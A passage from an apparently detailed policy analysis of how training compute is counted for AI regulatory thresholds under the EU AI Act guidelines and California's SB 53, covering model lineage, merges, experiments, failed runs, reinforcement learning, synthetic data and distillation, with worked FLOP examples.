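California also counts planned runs. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model and intends to use enough compute on it to pass the threshold. If it begins a base run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and already plans 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning for the same model, it is covered from the first day.

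SB 53 requires developers to report on each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A small update can therefore add to the compute total without requiring a new report. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has been substantially modified.

### Reporting only the best variant

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, recommends a simpler way to deal with product families in its paper *Measuring Training Compute*. If several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best of them in each fixed period, such as six months. The developer could choose the best by public or private benchmarks or by its own overall judgement. The Forum argues that assessing every variant would be very expensive and would reveal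 little more.

This would cut the number of reports but would not save much accounting, because a developer still needs a total for each variant to know which ones exceed the threshold. The choice of "best" is also a weak point because, as the Forum accepts, variants can have qualitatively different capabilities. A developer could report a model with high average scores while a variant that is better at, say, chemistry or hacking goes unexamined. The proposal allows extra reports on variants of particular interest, such as widely deployed ones, but only at the developer's discretion.

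Neither the EU nor California has adopted the six-month rule. The Commission's broad definition of a model has a similar effect on notifications, because a family of models made from one base needs only one notification. The provider still cannot ignore the weaker variants, because the duty to assess risks covers the whole lifecycle.

### Continued pre-training before and after release

Continued pre-training adds an arrow like any other. If it takes place before release, its compute counts in the EU, and in California at least where the change is material. If it takes place after release, whether its compute counts toward the EU total depends on how much weight one gives the words "prior to deployment" in recital 111.

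Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and releases it in January, then continues pre-training with another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and releases the updated weights in June. Under the Commission's approach, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider relying on the recital would argue that the total should stay at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP because the model was deployed in January.

That argument works only if the January and June versions are the same model. If June's version is a new model, all of the continued pre-training took place before its deployment, and the January model's compute also counts toward it because it builds on the January weights. To make the argument, the provider would have to accept the Commission's definition of a model but reject its way of counting the model's compute. A court could still agree, but planning compute around this reading would be a considerable risk.

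The developer should record the release date of each checkpoint on the graph so it can produce either figure. California's definition has no such cut-off.

### Starting from older weights

When a developer starts training a new model from an old model's final checkpoint, the trace continues back through the old model's history, in line with the Commission's rule on inherited compute.

Counting the compute used to train an earlier model can give a higher total for the option that needs less new compute. Suppose a developer could reach the same quality either by training from scratch with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP or by starting from an old model and adding 6 × 10²⁴. Reusing the weights saves a quarter of the new compute. But if the old model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which passes the EU threshold, while training from scratch would have stayed below it.

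Partial reuse, where a developer copies only some layers of an old model and fills the rest of the new one with random numbers, is harder to account for. The guidelines have no formula for apportioning the old compute according to the share of weights copied. It is safer to count all of it, because the old run trained its layers together and nobody can say how much of the compute went into each. If the logs of an old run no longer exist, the developer can still estimate its compute from the parameter and token counts.

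It may also be unclear whether a second large pre-training run on old weights starts a new model's lifecycle or continues the old one's. The compute used to produce the released weights is the same either way, but the answer affects the documentation, the compliance deadline and whether other products built on the old weights belong to the same model.

### Averaging checkpoints and merging models

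Developers often average the weights of several checkpoints from one run, which can make a model perform better on new material. Adding up the compute behind each checkpoint would count the same work more than once, because each checkpoint includes the work of the one before it. If a developer averages checkpoints saved after 7, 8 and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the three figures add up to 2.4 × 10²⁵, but the chips performed only 9 × 10²⁴. Erben and colleagues therefore treat this case as ordinary training and count only the compute added between checkpoints.

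When a developer merges separately trained models, the trace has to include the runs behind each one. If the models share a base, Erben and colleagues count the base once and add the compute unique to each model. Merging the chat assistant, coding model and translation model from the earlier example would give (8.0 + 1.0 + 1.5 + 0.6) × 10²⁴, or 11.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. The three branches now clearly belong together, because the merged model's weights derive from all of them.

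The European Commission's guidelines also count the compute behind merged weights, but they do not mention shared bases. Counting a shared base three times would be hard to defend, since the developer trained it only once. The guidelines and the study therefore lead to the same figure on this point.

Erben and colleagues recommend adding the unique compute of merged models, because a merge produces new weights. They note that merging two independently trained models adds up their compute without a proportional gain in capability. It is therefore reasonable to object that a strict rule could discourage a useful technique. This would affect normal practice, since some developers routinely train parallel branches and merge them.

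### Models assembled from parts

Erben and colleagues take a different approach when a developer builds a model from existing ones. They suggest using the compute of the largest component. In their example, a mixture-of-experts model made from ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP would count as 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 10²⁶. They reason that such a model mainly draws on capabilities its components already have.

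This fits poorly with their rule for merging. If the ten models shared no base, the counted total would be 10²⁶ FLOP if their weights were averaged, but a tenth of that if they were placed side by side as experts. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They had seen no evidence of this and chose the largest-component rule because it was practical. They added that regulators might need to count the compute of every component if developers exploited the rule.

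A provider should not rely on the lower figure in the EU. The Commission's rule on inherited compute makes no exception for mixture-of-experts models.

Many models that handle both text and images also combine parts that were trained separately. If a developer joins a language model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to an image model trained with 8 × 10²³, Erben and colleagues would add the two to get 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum would also add them if the developer trained the combined model further to integrate the parts. If the parts were never trained together, the Forum would treat them as separate models within one system, like a chatbot and the safety filter that screens its answers.

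Similarly, a product that only routes each question to one of several models has a separate compute total for each model rather than one for the whole product, because routing changes no weights. A single name in an app may stand for several sets of weights, so a developer needs to establish what the product contains before drawing the graph.

A long graph can have dozens of small arrows, and tracing each one precisely may not be worth the effort. The Forum would accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. The Commission has adopted neither figure. Its 30% margin applies to the accuracy of the whole estimate, so a provider that leaves out small runs should still estimate their combined size and record why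 it left them out.

### Counting the whole causal history

One proposal for overseeing large training runs would go much further than lineage. It would count every computation in a run's causal history back to September 2021, including the computation used to train the base model, any model that generated some of the training data, the models that generated those models' training data, and so on. A developer could stop tracing only where it could prove that an input was random or had existed before that date.

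Counting all the compute of any model that wrote some of the training data would close a way around compute thresholds. Without such a rule, a company can train a very large model, have it write training data, and use that data to train a smaller model with a much lower total. But the rule would also make totals almost useless for telling models apart. If a model were trained with 10²³ FLOP on text that included a few pages from a 10²⁶-FLOP model, its total would include all of the larger model's compute. The same would be true of every model trained on a copy of the web that contained those pages.

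Another problem with counting the training of models that supply data, according to Erben and colleagues, is that nobody can reliably work out how much of that compute improved the new model. The Commission avoids most of this problem by not counting publicly accessible synthetic data or the training of parent models used in distillation. A developer can trace its own weights from its own records, but tracing the history of everything it trained on would require the records of every company whose models had written text on the web.

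## Experiments, failed runs and discarded branches

Tracing a model back from its released weights leaves out trial runs, failed runs and abandoned versions. At some companies that work costs several times as much as the runs that led to the released weights, so counting it can change a model's total more than any error in measuring utilisation.

### How much compute goes to experiments

OpenAI rented nearly all of its compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion that year on compute for research and development, and that roughly a tenth of this went to the final runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

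The $5 billion comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the fourth quarter. They put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which gives $2 billion of research compute for 2024. If OpenAI had spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the final runs' share would be about 7%.

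The cost of the final runs is also uncertain. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive of them, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The cost is $130 million at the low end of every range and $1.2 billion at the high end. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so final runs were very probably a minority of the spending, although their share could be well above or below a tenth.

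Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those figures with the estimated cost of the companies' released models.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
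|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%.

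These are all shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. If final runs took 10% of the GPU-hours and everything else ran at half their utilisation, they would account for 18% of the FLOP. The split may also have changed since 2024. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

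The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases its OLMo language models openly, found that developing a series of models had about half the environmental impact of the final training runs. By that measure, final runs made up about two-thirds of the total, a far larger share than at OpenAI. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said training its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) object in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that the widely quoted figure also leaves out the training of R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek used in producing V3.

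Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post that cites a clarification by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish. Some of the models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

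*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outsiders had generally assumed more compute. Vladimir Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models. In a reply to the forum post, he considered what would follow if the true figure were a quarter of that.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 56 million H100-hours at 50% utilisation, which would cost $110 million at $2 an hour. That is about 1% of Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Serving customers accounts for some of the difference, but an estimate of a Claude model's training compute based on the size of that bill would be far too high.

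### What the exclusions cover

A developer has to establish what passed from an experiment to the released model before applying the European Commission's exclusion for "lessons learnt by humans".

Suppose a team trains 200 small models at 10²² FLOP each to choose a learning rate and data mixture. If the researchers read the results and type the best settings into the final run, none of the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP counts. If the final run also starts from the weights of one small model, the 10²² FLOP used to train that model count. If the team adds text generated by the small models to its private training data, the compute used to generate that text counts too.

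An experiment excluded from a model's compute total may have to be counted long after it ends, if another team uses one of its checkpoints or data sets to train that model. The run register should keep experimental outputs traceable even if nobody expects to use them again.

The words "by humans" have become harder to apply since the Commission wrote them in 2025. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven work made up about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute, according to EconoTimes. If an AI agent runs an experiment, reads the result and changes the settings of the next training run, no human has learnt the lesson. On a literal reading, the exclusion does not apply, and the compute counts under the general rule because it contributed to the model's capabilities. But the experiment still affects the model through knowledge about how to train it, as before, and the Commission presents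 its exclusions as examples, not a closed list. A provider could reasonably exclude such work for now, but it should record the amount, which is likely to grow.

The guidelines do not mention discarded branches by name. The Frontier Model Forum does, and would exclude them because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues also exclude "discarded branches or failed experiments", but their test is more exact. It leaves out compute that neither updates the released model's weights nor produces outputs that feed into the calculations that do. The test applies in the same way whether a human or an AI agent read the results.

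### Whether experiments should count

The argument for excluding this compute is that the threshold is meant to indicate what a model can do. If two companies train identical models with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, and one of them first spent 5 × 10²⁴ on failed experiments, the models are equally capable. Counting the experiments would put only the less efficient company's model above the EU threshold.

An experiment that finds a better training technique may improve every model a company makes for years, and nobody can say how much of the experiment's compute belongs to each. Counting all of it toward every model would soon put small models over the threshold, while dividing it would make each model's total depend on how many models the company later released.

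Lessons also spread between companies. Denain and Wu note that a developer behind the leaders can learn from publications, rumours, or seeing that something is possible. Its models benefit from experiments run on another company's cloud account. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share does not. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

The main argument for counting experiments is that they contribute to a model's capability. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has called them essential before a developer commits to a long and costly run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Leaving experiments out of the total can also rank a model below one that took less compute to develop. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute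 overall.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the compute available for research. With the same staff, doubling that compute would speed up progress by 37%. The exponents are assumptions, but it is hard to dispute the basic claim that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work.

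Tadepalli concludes that this favours rules restricting research compute. Such rules would apply to a company's compute as a whole, so experiments would not have to be divided between models. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) draft a definition for such limits. They would rather include work that turns out not to speed up AI progress than miss work that does. That makes sense for a company-wide limit, but the same preference in a per-model rule would blur the distinction between models.

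### Casper and colleagues' alternative

Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses upstream of the finished system, including discarded branches. They were responding to the Forum's advice and the Commission's draft guidelines, before the final guidelines appeared. They worry that developers under pressure to report a low figure will classify as much work as possible under whatever headings the rules leave out.

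They allow two exemptions. Developers could leave out the compute used to produce open models and data that they obtain for free, although regulators might still count it if the same developer released the resource within the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, resume training it and report only the compute used after that. Developers could also leave out compute used solely to reduce risks to society, such as by filtering child sexual abuse material from training data, if this does not make the model more capable.

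Developers could hide training compute by relabelling runs as experiments, but carefully tracing the released weights back through earlier checkpoints limits this. If a run's checkpoint leads to the released weights, its compute counts even if the developer called it an experiment. Tracing weights can miss work that reaches the model by another route. A developer might record a batch of generated text as a failed experiment and quietly train on the usable part, or write off a large model as discarded after using it to teach a smaller one. To catch this, an auditor needs records of data as well as weights.

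Counting everything upstream would close these gaps, but it requires a way to decide which model each experiment is upstream of. Casper and colleagues accept that basic research is a grey area. They suggest policymakers might regulate developers or model families instead of single models, but leave the details for later work. Their principle is therefore easier to apply to a company than to one of its models.

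The itemised reports that Casper and colleagues propose would work whether or not experiments count towards the total. For each activity, the developer would describe its purpose, explain any exemption or estimate, and show how it calculated the compute and cost. For example, a regulator could see that a model with a total of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP also had 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of excluded work, and ask about the largest items. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such reports would add to developers' costs and could expose sensitive information. For a threshold that applies to one model, leaving experiments out of the total but listing them in the report seems the best compromise, because it keeps totals comparable and makes it easier to spot training relabelled as experiments.

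They also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that an activity below one can still be covered by the other. Paying people to write data, for example, is expensive but takes almost no compute.

### Crashes, rollbacks and fresh starts

When a training run crashes, the work since the last checkpoint is lost. Suppose 10,000 H100s train a model for 90 days at 40% utilisation and save a checkpoint every hour. They perform about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP an hour, or 3.1 × 10²⁵ in all. If the run crashes 200 times and loses half an hour of work each time, the chips repeat 100 hours of training. About 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5% of the total, then contributed nothing to the released weights.

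The lost steps did not contribute to the model's capabilities, so they fall outside the Commission's general rule. The Forum's rule on discarded versions and Erben and colleagues' test also exclude them. Casper and colleagues would presumably count them. They count even multiplications by zero, which in theory do nothing for the model, because the hardware carries them out.

The counting method affects how easily a developer can leave out the lost steps. The formula 6 × P × D omits them automatically if D covers only the tokens on the surviving path. A counter that records every token sent to the chips includes them. The hardware method also includes them, but it can overstate the total if the developer applies the utilisation of a smoothly running job to the hours the cluster spent restarting.

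A rollback is a deliberate return to an earlier checkpoint. During training, a model's error sometimes jumps and does not recover. Engineers may then return to a checkpoint from before the jump, skip the data that seemed to cause it, lower the learning rate and continue. The abandoned stretch is a short discarded branch, and what the engineers learnt from it fits the Commission's exclusion well. Some developers may have software that rolls back automatically, which makes the stretch more like a crash. The weights are the same either way, so there is no good reason for the compute total to depend on whether engineers or software made the decision.

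Excluding the compute spent on abandoned stretches of training can keep a model below a threshold. If the surviving path took 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the abandoned stretches took 1.1 × 10²⁴, the chips performed 1.03 × 10²⁵, but the model's total is below 10²⁵. A provider that relies on this exclusion needs records of which checkpoint each stretch started from and where it ended. It also needs to keep the abandoned checkpoints out of the final model, because averaging one of them into the released weights would make the compute behind it count toward the total.

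Suppose a developer discovers a fault in its data 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP into a full-size run, abandons the run, starts again from random weights and finishes with another 8 × 10²⁴. The total is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the final model benefited only from what the developer learned from the first run. The exclusion depends on how the compute helped the model, not on why the developer used it, so it applies even though the first run was meant to produce a product, unlike the exploratory project in the Commission's example. If the second run had started from a checkpoint saved 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP into the first, those 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count as well.

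### Keeping the best of several runs

The hardest case is a developer that makes several attempts and releases the best. Suppose it pre-trains a base model with 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, makes ten copies and fine-tunes each one separately using 4 × 10²³ FLOP. It tests all ten, releases the best and deletes the rest. Pre-training and the released copy's fine-tuning total 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting the fine-tuning of all ten copies raises the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

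The Forum would leave out the nine losing runs, as would Erben and colleagues, because none of those runs changed the released weights. Casper and colleagues would count all ten. The Commission's guidelines do not settle whether to count the losing runs, and two of their provisions support opposite answers.

The Commission counts rejected synthetic samples, and its reasoning seems to apply to losing runs too, since a provider can hardly pick the best of ten runs without performing all ten. A provider could argue that the nine losing runs fall under the exclusion for lessons learnt by humans, because they only taught its staff which version to release. But the same could be said of staff who read 100 samples and chose ten, and the Commission still counts the rejected samples. If choosing a winner counted as a lesson, the rule on rejected samples would cover very little.

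The provider has a better argument if the ten runs differed by design. Suppose each used a different mixture of data, and the fourth performed best. The developer has learnt which mixture to use again, and another run with it should do about as well, so the other nine runs look like experiments. If the runs differed only in their random starting conditions, the developer has no recipe to reuse. The gain came from making ten attempts and keeping the luckiest, which is much closer to generating 100 samples and keeping ten.

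Picking the best of several runs that differ only by chance usually brings a modest gain. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The scores may differ very little, so counting all ten runs could overstate how much the extra compute improved the model. This is a fair objection to the stricter reading, but it applies equally to rejected samples, which the Commission counts in full.

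Some methods, such as population-based training, build selection into training itself. Software trains many copies of a model side by side, regularly replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest, and changes their settings. Tracing the winner back gives a single line of descent, even though the method could not have worked without the copies it dropped. The case for counting every copy's compute is stronger here than for ten separate runs, because the selection directly determines which weights survive, with no person drawing lessons between rounds.

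The state definitions are no clearer. California's wording appears to cover the nine losing rounds, because in them the developer fine-tuned a preceding foundation model, but those rounds didn't help train the model that customers use. A developer that keeps the best of several runs should calculate its total with and without the others. The EU guidelines don't clearly support using the smaller figure, so if only the larger one exceeds the EU threshold, the developer should either explain its choice to the Commission before release or notify based on the larger figure.

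## Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each problem and may learn only from the good ones, so whether to count the failed attempts is a constant question within a single run. The same question arises when a developer generates training data or uses a large model to teach a smaller one. These stages are the hardest to count because much of their compute goes into generating text, which updates no weights and saves no checkpoint. Tracing a released model back through its checkpoints therefore misses this compute. On a cloud account, generating text for training looks like serving customers because the chips run the same forward passes.

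### One reinforcement-learning step

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters is learning to solve math problems. Copies of the model write 16 answers to one problem, each about 10,000 tokens long. Generation takes 2 × P FLOP per token, where P is the number of active parameters, so these 160,000 tokens take 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A program then compares each final answer with the known solution, which takes almost no compute, and finds that four are correct.

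The next step is to update the model's weights. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, give wrong answers a weight of zero and divide the credit equally among the right ones, so the chips run forward and backward passes on only the four correct answers. At 6 × P per token, that takes 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than it took to write the 16 answers. If all 16 had been wrong, the model's weights would not have changed, but generating the answers would have taken just as much compute. Other methods also train on wrong answers, to make them less likely, so the update covers all 16 and takes 9.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

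The copies then load the new weights and try more problems. In Song and colleagues' system, generation and training run at the same time, and the generator loads new weights only at intervals. A developer can therefore have one job on its account that only generates text and another that only trains.

### Adding up a whole run

For a complete run, the calculation is:

C = 2 × P × G + 6 × P × T

G is the number of tokens generated, and T is the number of tokens trained on, counting a token twice if the developer trains on it twice. If the model above generates 1 trillion tokens and trains on half of them, generation takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP and the updates take 3 × 10²³. The total is 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 5% of the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

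Generation accounts for a quarter of the total compute if the developer trains on all the tokens it generates, and more than three-quarters if it trains on only a tenth of them.

In the EU, all of the trillion tokens count, because rollouts fall under the European Commission's rule on private synthetic data. The state laws include reinforcement learning without separating generation from updates. The natural reading is that they cover both, since a model must generate its own answers before it can learn from them. A developer that counted only the updates would report 3 × 10²³ FLOP, but the true figure would be two-thirds higher, far outside the 30% margin that the Commission allows.

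Token counts from the training software can also leave out text that the model reads. A coding agent might read 50,000 tokens of existing code before writing 5,000 of its own, and each token it reads also needs a forward pass. For agents, G should therefore include the prompts and tool results the model processes, as well as the tokens it writes.

### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

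Published figures for reinforcement learning's share of compute range from under a tenth to more than half. The most detailed ones come from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which measured each stage of developing Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the final runs behind the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, reinforcement learning took 95,900 of about 1.22 million GPU-hours, or 8%. Generating rollouts took 68,500 of those hours and updating the weights took 27,400. Across the whole family, including experiments, reinforcement learning took 17% of the GPU-hours, not counting those spent generating training data in advance.

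Reinforcement learning accounted for a much smaller share of the reasoning model's FLOP than of its GPU-hours. The model trained on about 18.7 billion tokens during reinforcement learning, compared with 6 trillion in pre-training. Even if it generated five times as many tokens as it trained on, reinforcement learning would have added less than 1% to its pre-training FLOP. The share of GPU-hours is higher because generation uses chips less fully and the training chips spent most of their time waiting for rollouts. Estimating this stage's FLOP from its share of the bill would therefore give too high a figure.

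DeepSeek's R1 models used relatively more compute for post-training, which means everything after pre-training. Erben and colleagues put it at about 20% of R1's compute. Epoch AI gives a similar figure for R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning took a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. That reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 71%.

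Composer 1.5, a model from the coding-tool company Cursor, has the highest reported share of compute used for reinforcement learning. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that Cursor disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training the base model. Composer 1.5 is a specialised product and may not be typical of general-purpose models. But the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that AI companies more broadly were concentrating on scaling up compute for reinforcement learning and that major gains in capability were coming from it.

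In its essay with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training could not keep up that pace for long, because a stage that starts at a tenth of pre-training compute catches up after one tenfold increase and can then grow only as fast as the developer's supply of chips.

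More reinforcement learning is not always the best use of a fixed budget, either. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different splits of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. For larger models, extra reinforcement learning made little difference to the chance of finding at least one right answer in 16 attempts, and sometimes slightly reduced it. This suggests that the share varies too much between models for a developer to use another company's figure.

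When reinforcement learning makes up a large share of training compute, leaving out generation can put a model's total below a regulatory threshold. If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, with generation and updates in the same 2:3 ratio as before, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Without generation, it would be 9.4 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

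### AlphaGo Zero and Tülu

AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, is an extreme example of a model using more compute to generate training data than to update its weights. Its neural network suggested moves, a tree search explored how the game might continue from each one, and the network then trained on the search's improved suggestions. According to Erben and colleagues, the search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move, while training on the move took 10¹¹, so counting only the weight updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

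AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so it would not be a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act. Erben and colleagues use it to show why compute used to generate data sometimes has to count toward training. They include compute if it directly updates the model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's positions meet the second condition because they came from the network's own play at that point in training and would have been much less useful for training a different network.

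The other case, Tülu 405B, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that the Allen Institute trained further. One stage was preference tuning, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. The developers collected answers to a set of prompts from Tülu and a pool of other models, had another capable model, such as GPT-4o, grade them, and paired useful answers with less useful ones. Training then compares how likely each answer is under the model being trained and under a frozen copy of it, called the reference model.

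Erben and colleagues count 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training and 2 for the reference model's forward pass. With 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens, that comes to about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Llama's original training took about 80,000 times as much. Tülu's average score across a set of tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

The figure excludes the compute used to write and grade the answers, because other developers could reuse them. It includes the compute for the reference model's output, because that output is useful only for training this model. In the EU, the compute used to write the answers would also count if they were private. This makes little difference for Tülu, since even a hundred times as much compute would be about 0.1% of the total. But it could matter for a developer that used the same pipeline to generate trillions of tokens and kept only a few.

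### Private and public synthetic data

If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and keeps 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. When selection is this strict, producing the data can take more compute than training on it. If the generator and the model being trained both have P parameters, each token kept takes 20 × P FLOP to produce and 6 × P FLOP to train on.

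Generating synthetic data can also take a large share of an ordinary language model's compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, according to Epoch AI, which calls this a relatively extreme case. Morrison and colleagues report that the Allen Institute used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to generate data for Olmo 3. The final training runs took 1.5 million GPU-hours on a different cluster. The two figures are not directly comparable because the chips differ, but someone who looked only at the training cluster's account would have missed the data generation.

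The Commission's rule covers any private synthetic data that a model trains on, whoever generated it. A developer that buys a data set therefore needs to know the size of the model that generated it, how many tokens that model generated and how many the seller rejected. Much of phi-4's data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose parameter count OpenAI has not published. A developer that uses data from such a model can only estimate the compute and record its assumptions. Future contracts could require data suppliers to provide a FLOP figure.

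Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training and 3 × 10²⁴ to generate a synthetic data set. If the data stay private, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer publishes the data, it can argue that the total falls to 8 × 10²⁴, although the model has not changed. The Commission excludes public data because a developer may not recognise it as synthetic, but that reason does not apply to the company that made it. The guidelines also do not cover the case where a company publishes the samples it kept but not the ones it rejected. Counting the rejected samples would be safer, since they remain private.

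Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic data whether or not it is public. They compare it to human-written text, which a developer can store and use to train many models. They also argue that auditors would struggle to tell which parts of a data set were synthetic or which model had written them. They worry about treating companies that generate their own data differently from those that buy it. But they acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act supports including it.

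The distinction between reusable data and data tied to the model's current state is hard to apply to newer training methods. Song and colleagues store ordinary text and rollouts together and train on both with the same formula. The rollouts can come from the model itself, an older copy or a different model. Whether a given rollout is "reusable" then depends on small details of the set-up. The Commission's rule avoids this problem because private rollouts and private synthetic data both count.

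What a developer calls the process may matter more in California, whose definition names reinforcement learning but not synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and updates and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate answers. If it calls the process reinforcement learning, both amounts count, and the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the state's threshold of 10²⁶. If it generates the same answers in advance and calls the next stage fine-tuning, it can argue that only 9 × 10²⁵ counts. This argument is unreliable if the model being trained generated the answers and the process alternates between generating answers and training on them.

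Models can also help prepare data without writing any of it, by grading web pages for quality or testing which problems are worth including. The Allen Institute had models attempt problems for Olmo 3 and dropped the problems that were too easy. This work contributes to capability, so it appears to fall under the Commission's general rule even when the final model isn't trained on any of the generated text. The amount of compute depends mainly on the size of the grader. A model with 1 billion parameters uses 6 × 10²² FLOP to read 30 trillion tokens, while one with 70 billion uses 4.2 × 10²⁴, almost half the EU threshold.

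Public estimates often leave all of this out. Epoch AI's estimates include pre-training and post-training compute but exclude synthetic data generation. The figure a company sends to the Commission could therefore be much higher than Epoch AI's for the same model, even if both are correct.

### One data set, several models

The guidelines do not specify how to divide the compute used to generate a data set when a developer trains several models on it. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate private data and trains three models on all of it. The table shows two ways of assigning that compute, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

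| | Other training compute | Total with the data counted in full | Total with the data split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Model B | 5.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Model C | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Sum | 14.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 |

With an equal split, the totals add up to the compute the chips performed. But it has the same flaw as splitting a shared base run. Model A's total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the company trained only A, and training model B on the same data would lower it to 9.5 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold. Counting the data in full toward each model avoids this and follows the Commission's wording more closely, since each model trained on all the data.

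If a model uses only part of a data set, it seems reasonable to count only part of the compute used to produce it, because samples, unlike the layers of a trained network, can be separated. If model C trained on a random 5% of the data, its share would be 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, including the compute for the rejected samples behind that 5%. But if the developer searched the whole data set for the 5% that suited model C best, the full 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP should count, for the same reason as in the 100-sample example. The developer therefore needs to record how it chose the data as well as how much it used.

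### Distillation

Epoch AI points out that distillation uses compute in three ways: training the large model (the teacher), running the teacher to produce material for the smaller model (the student), and training the student. The teacher may generate text for the student. It may also process existing text and, at each point, output its probabilities for the possible next tokens, which contain more information than the actual next token alone.

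The table shows the costs for a teacher with 1 trillion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, and a student with 50 billion, trained on 10 trillion. The teacher outputs its probabilities for every token the student trains on.

| Activity | FLOP | Treatment in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Excluded |
| Running the teacher for the student | 2 × 10²⁵ | Counted if the output is private |
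| Training the student | 3 × 10²⁴ | Counted |

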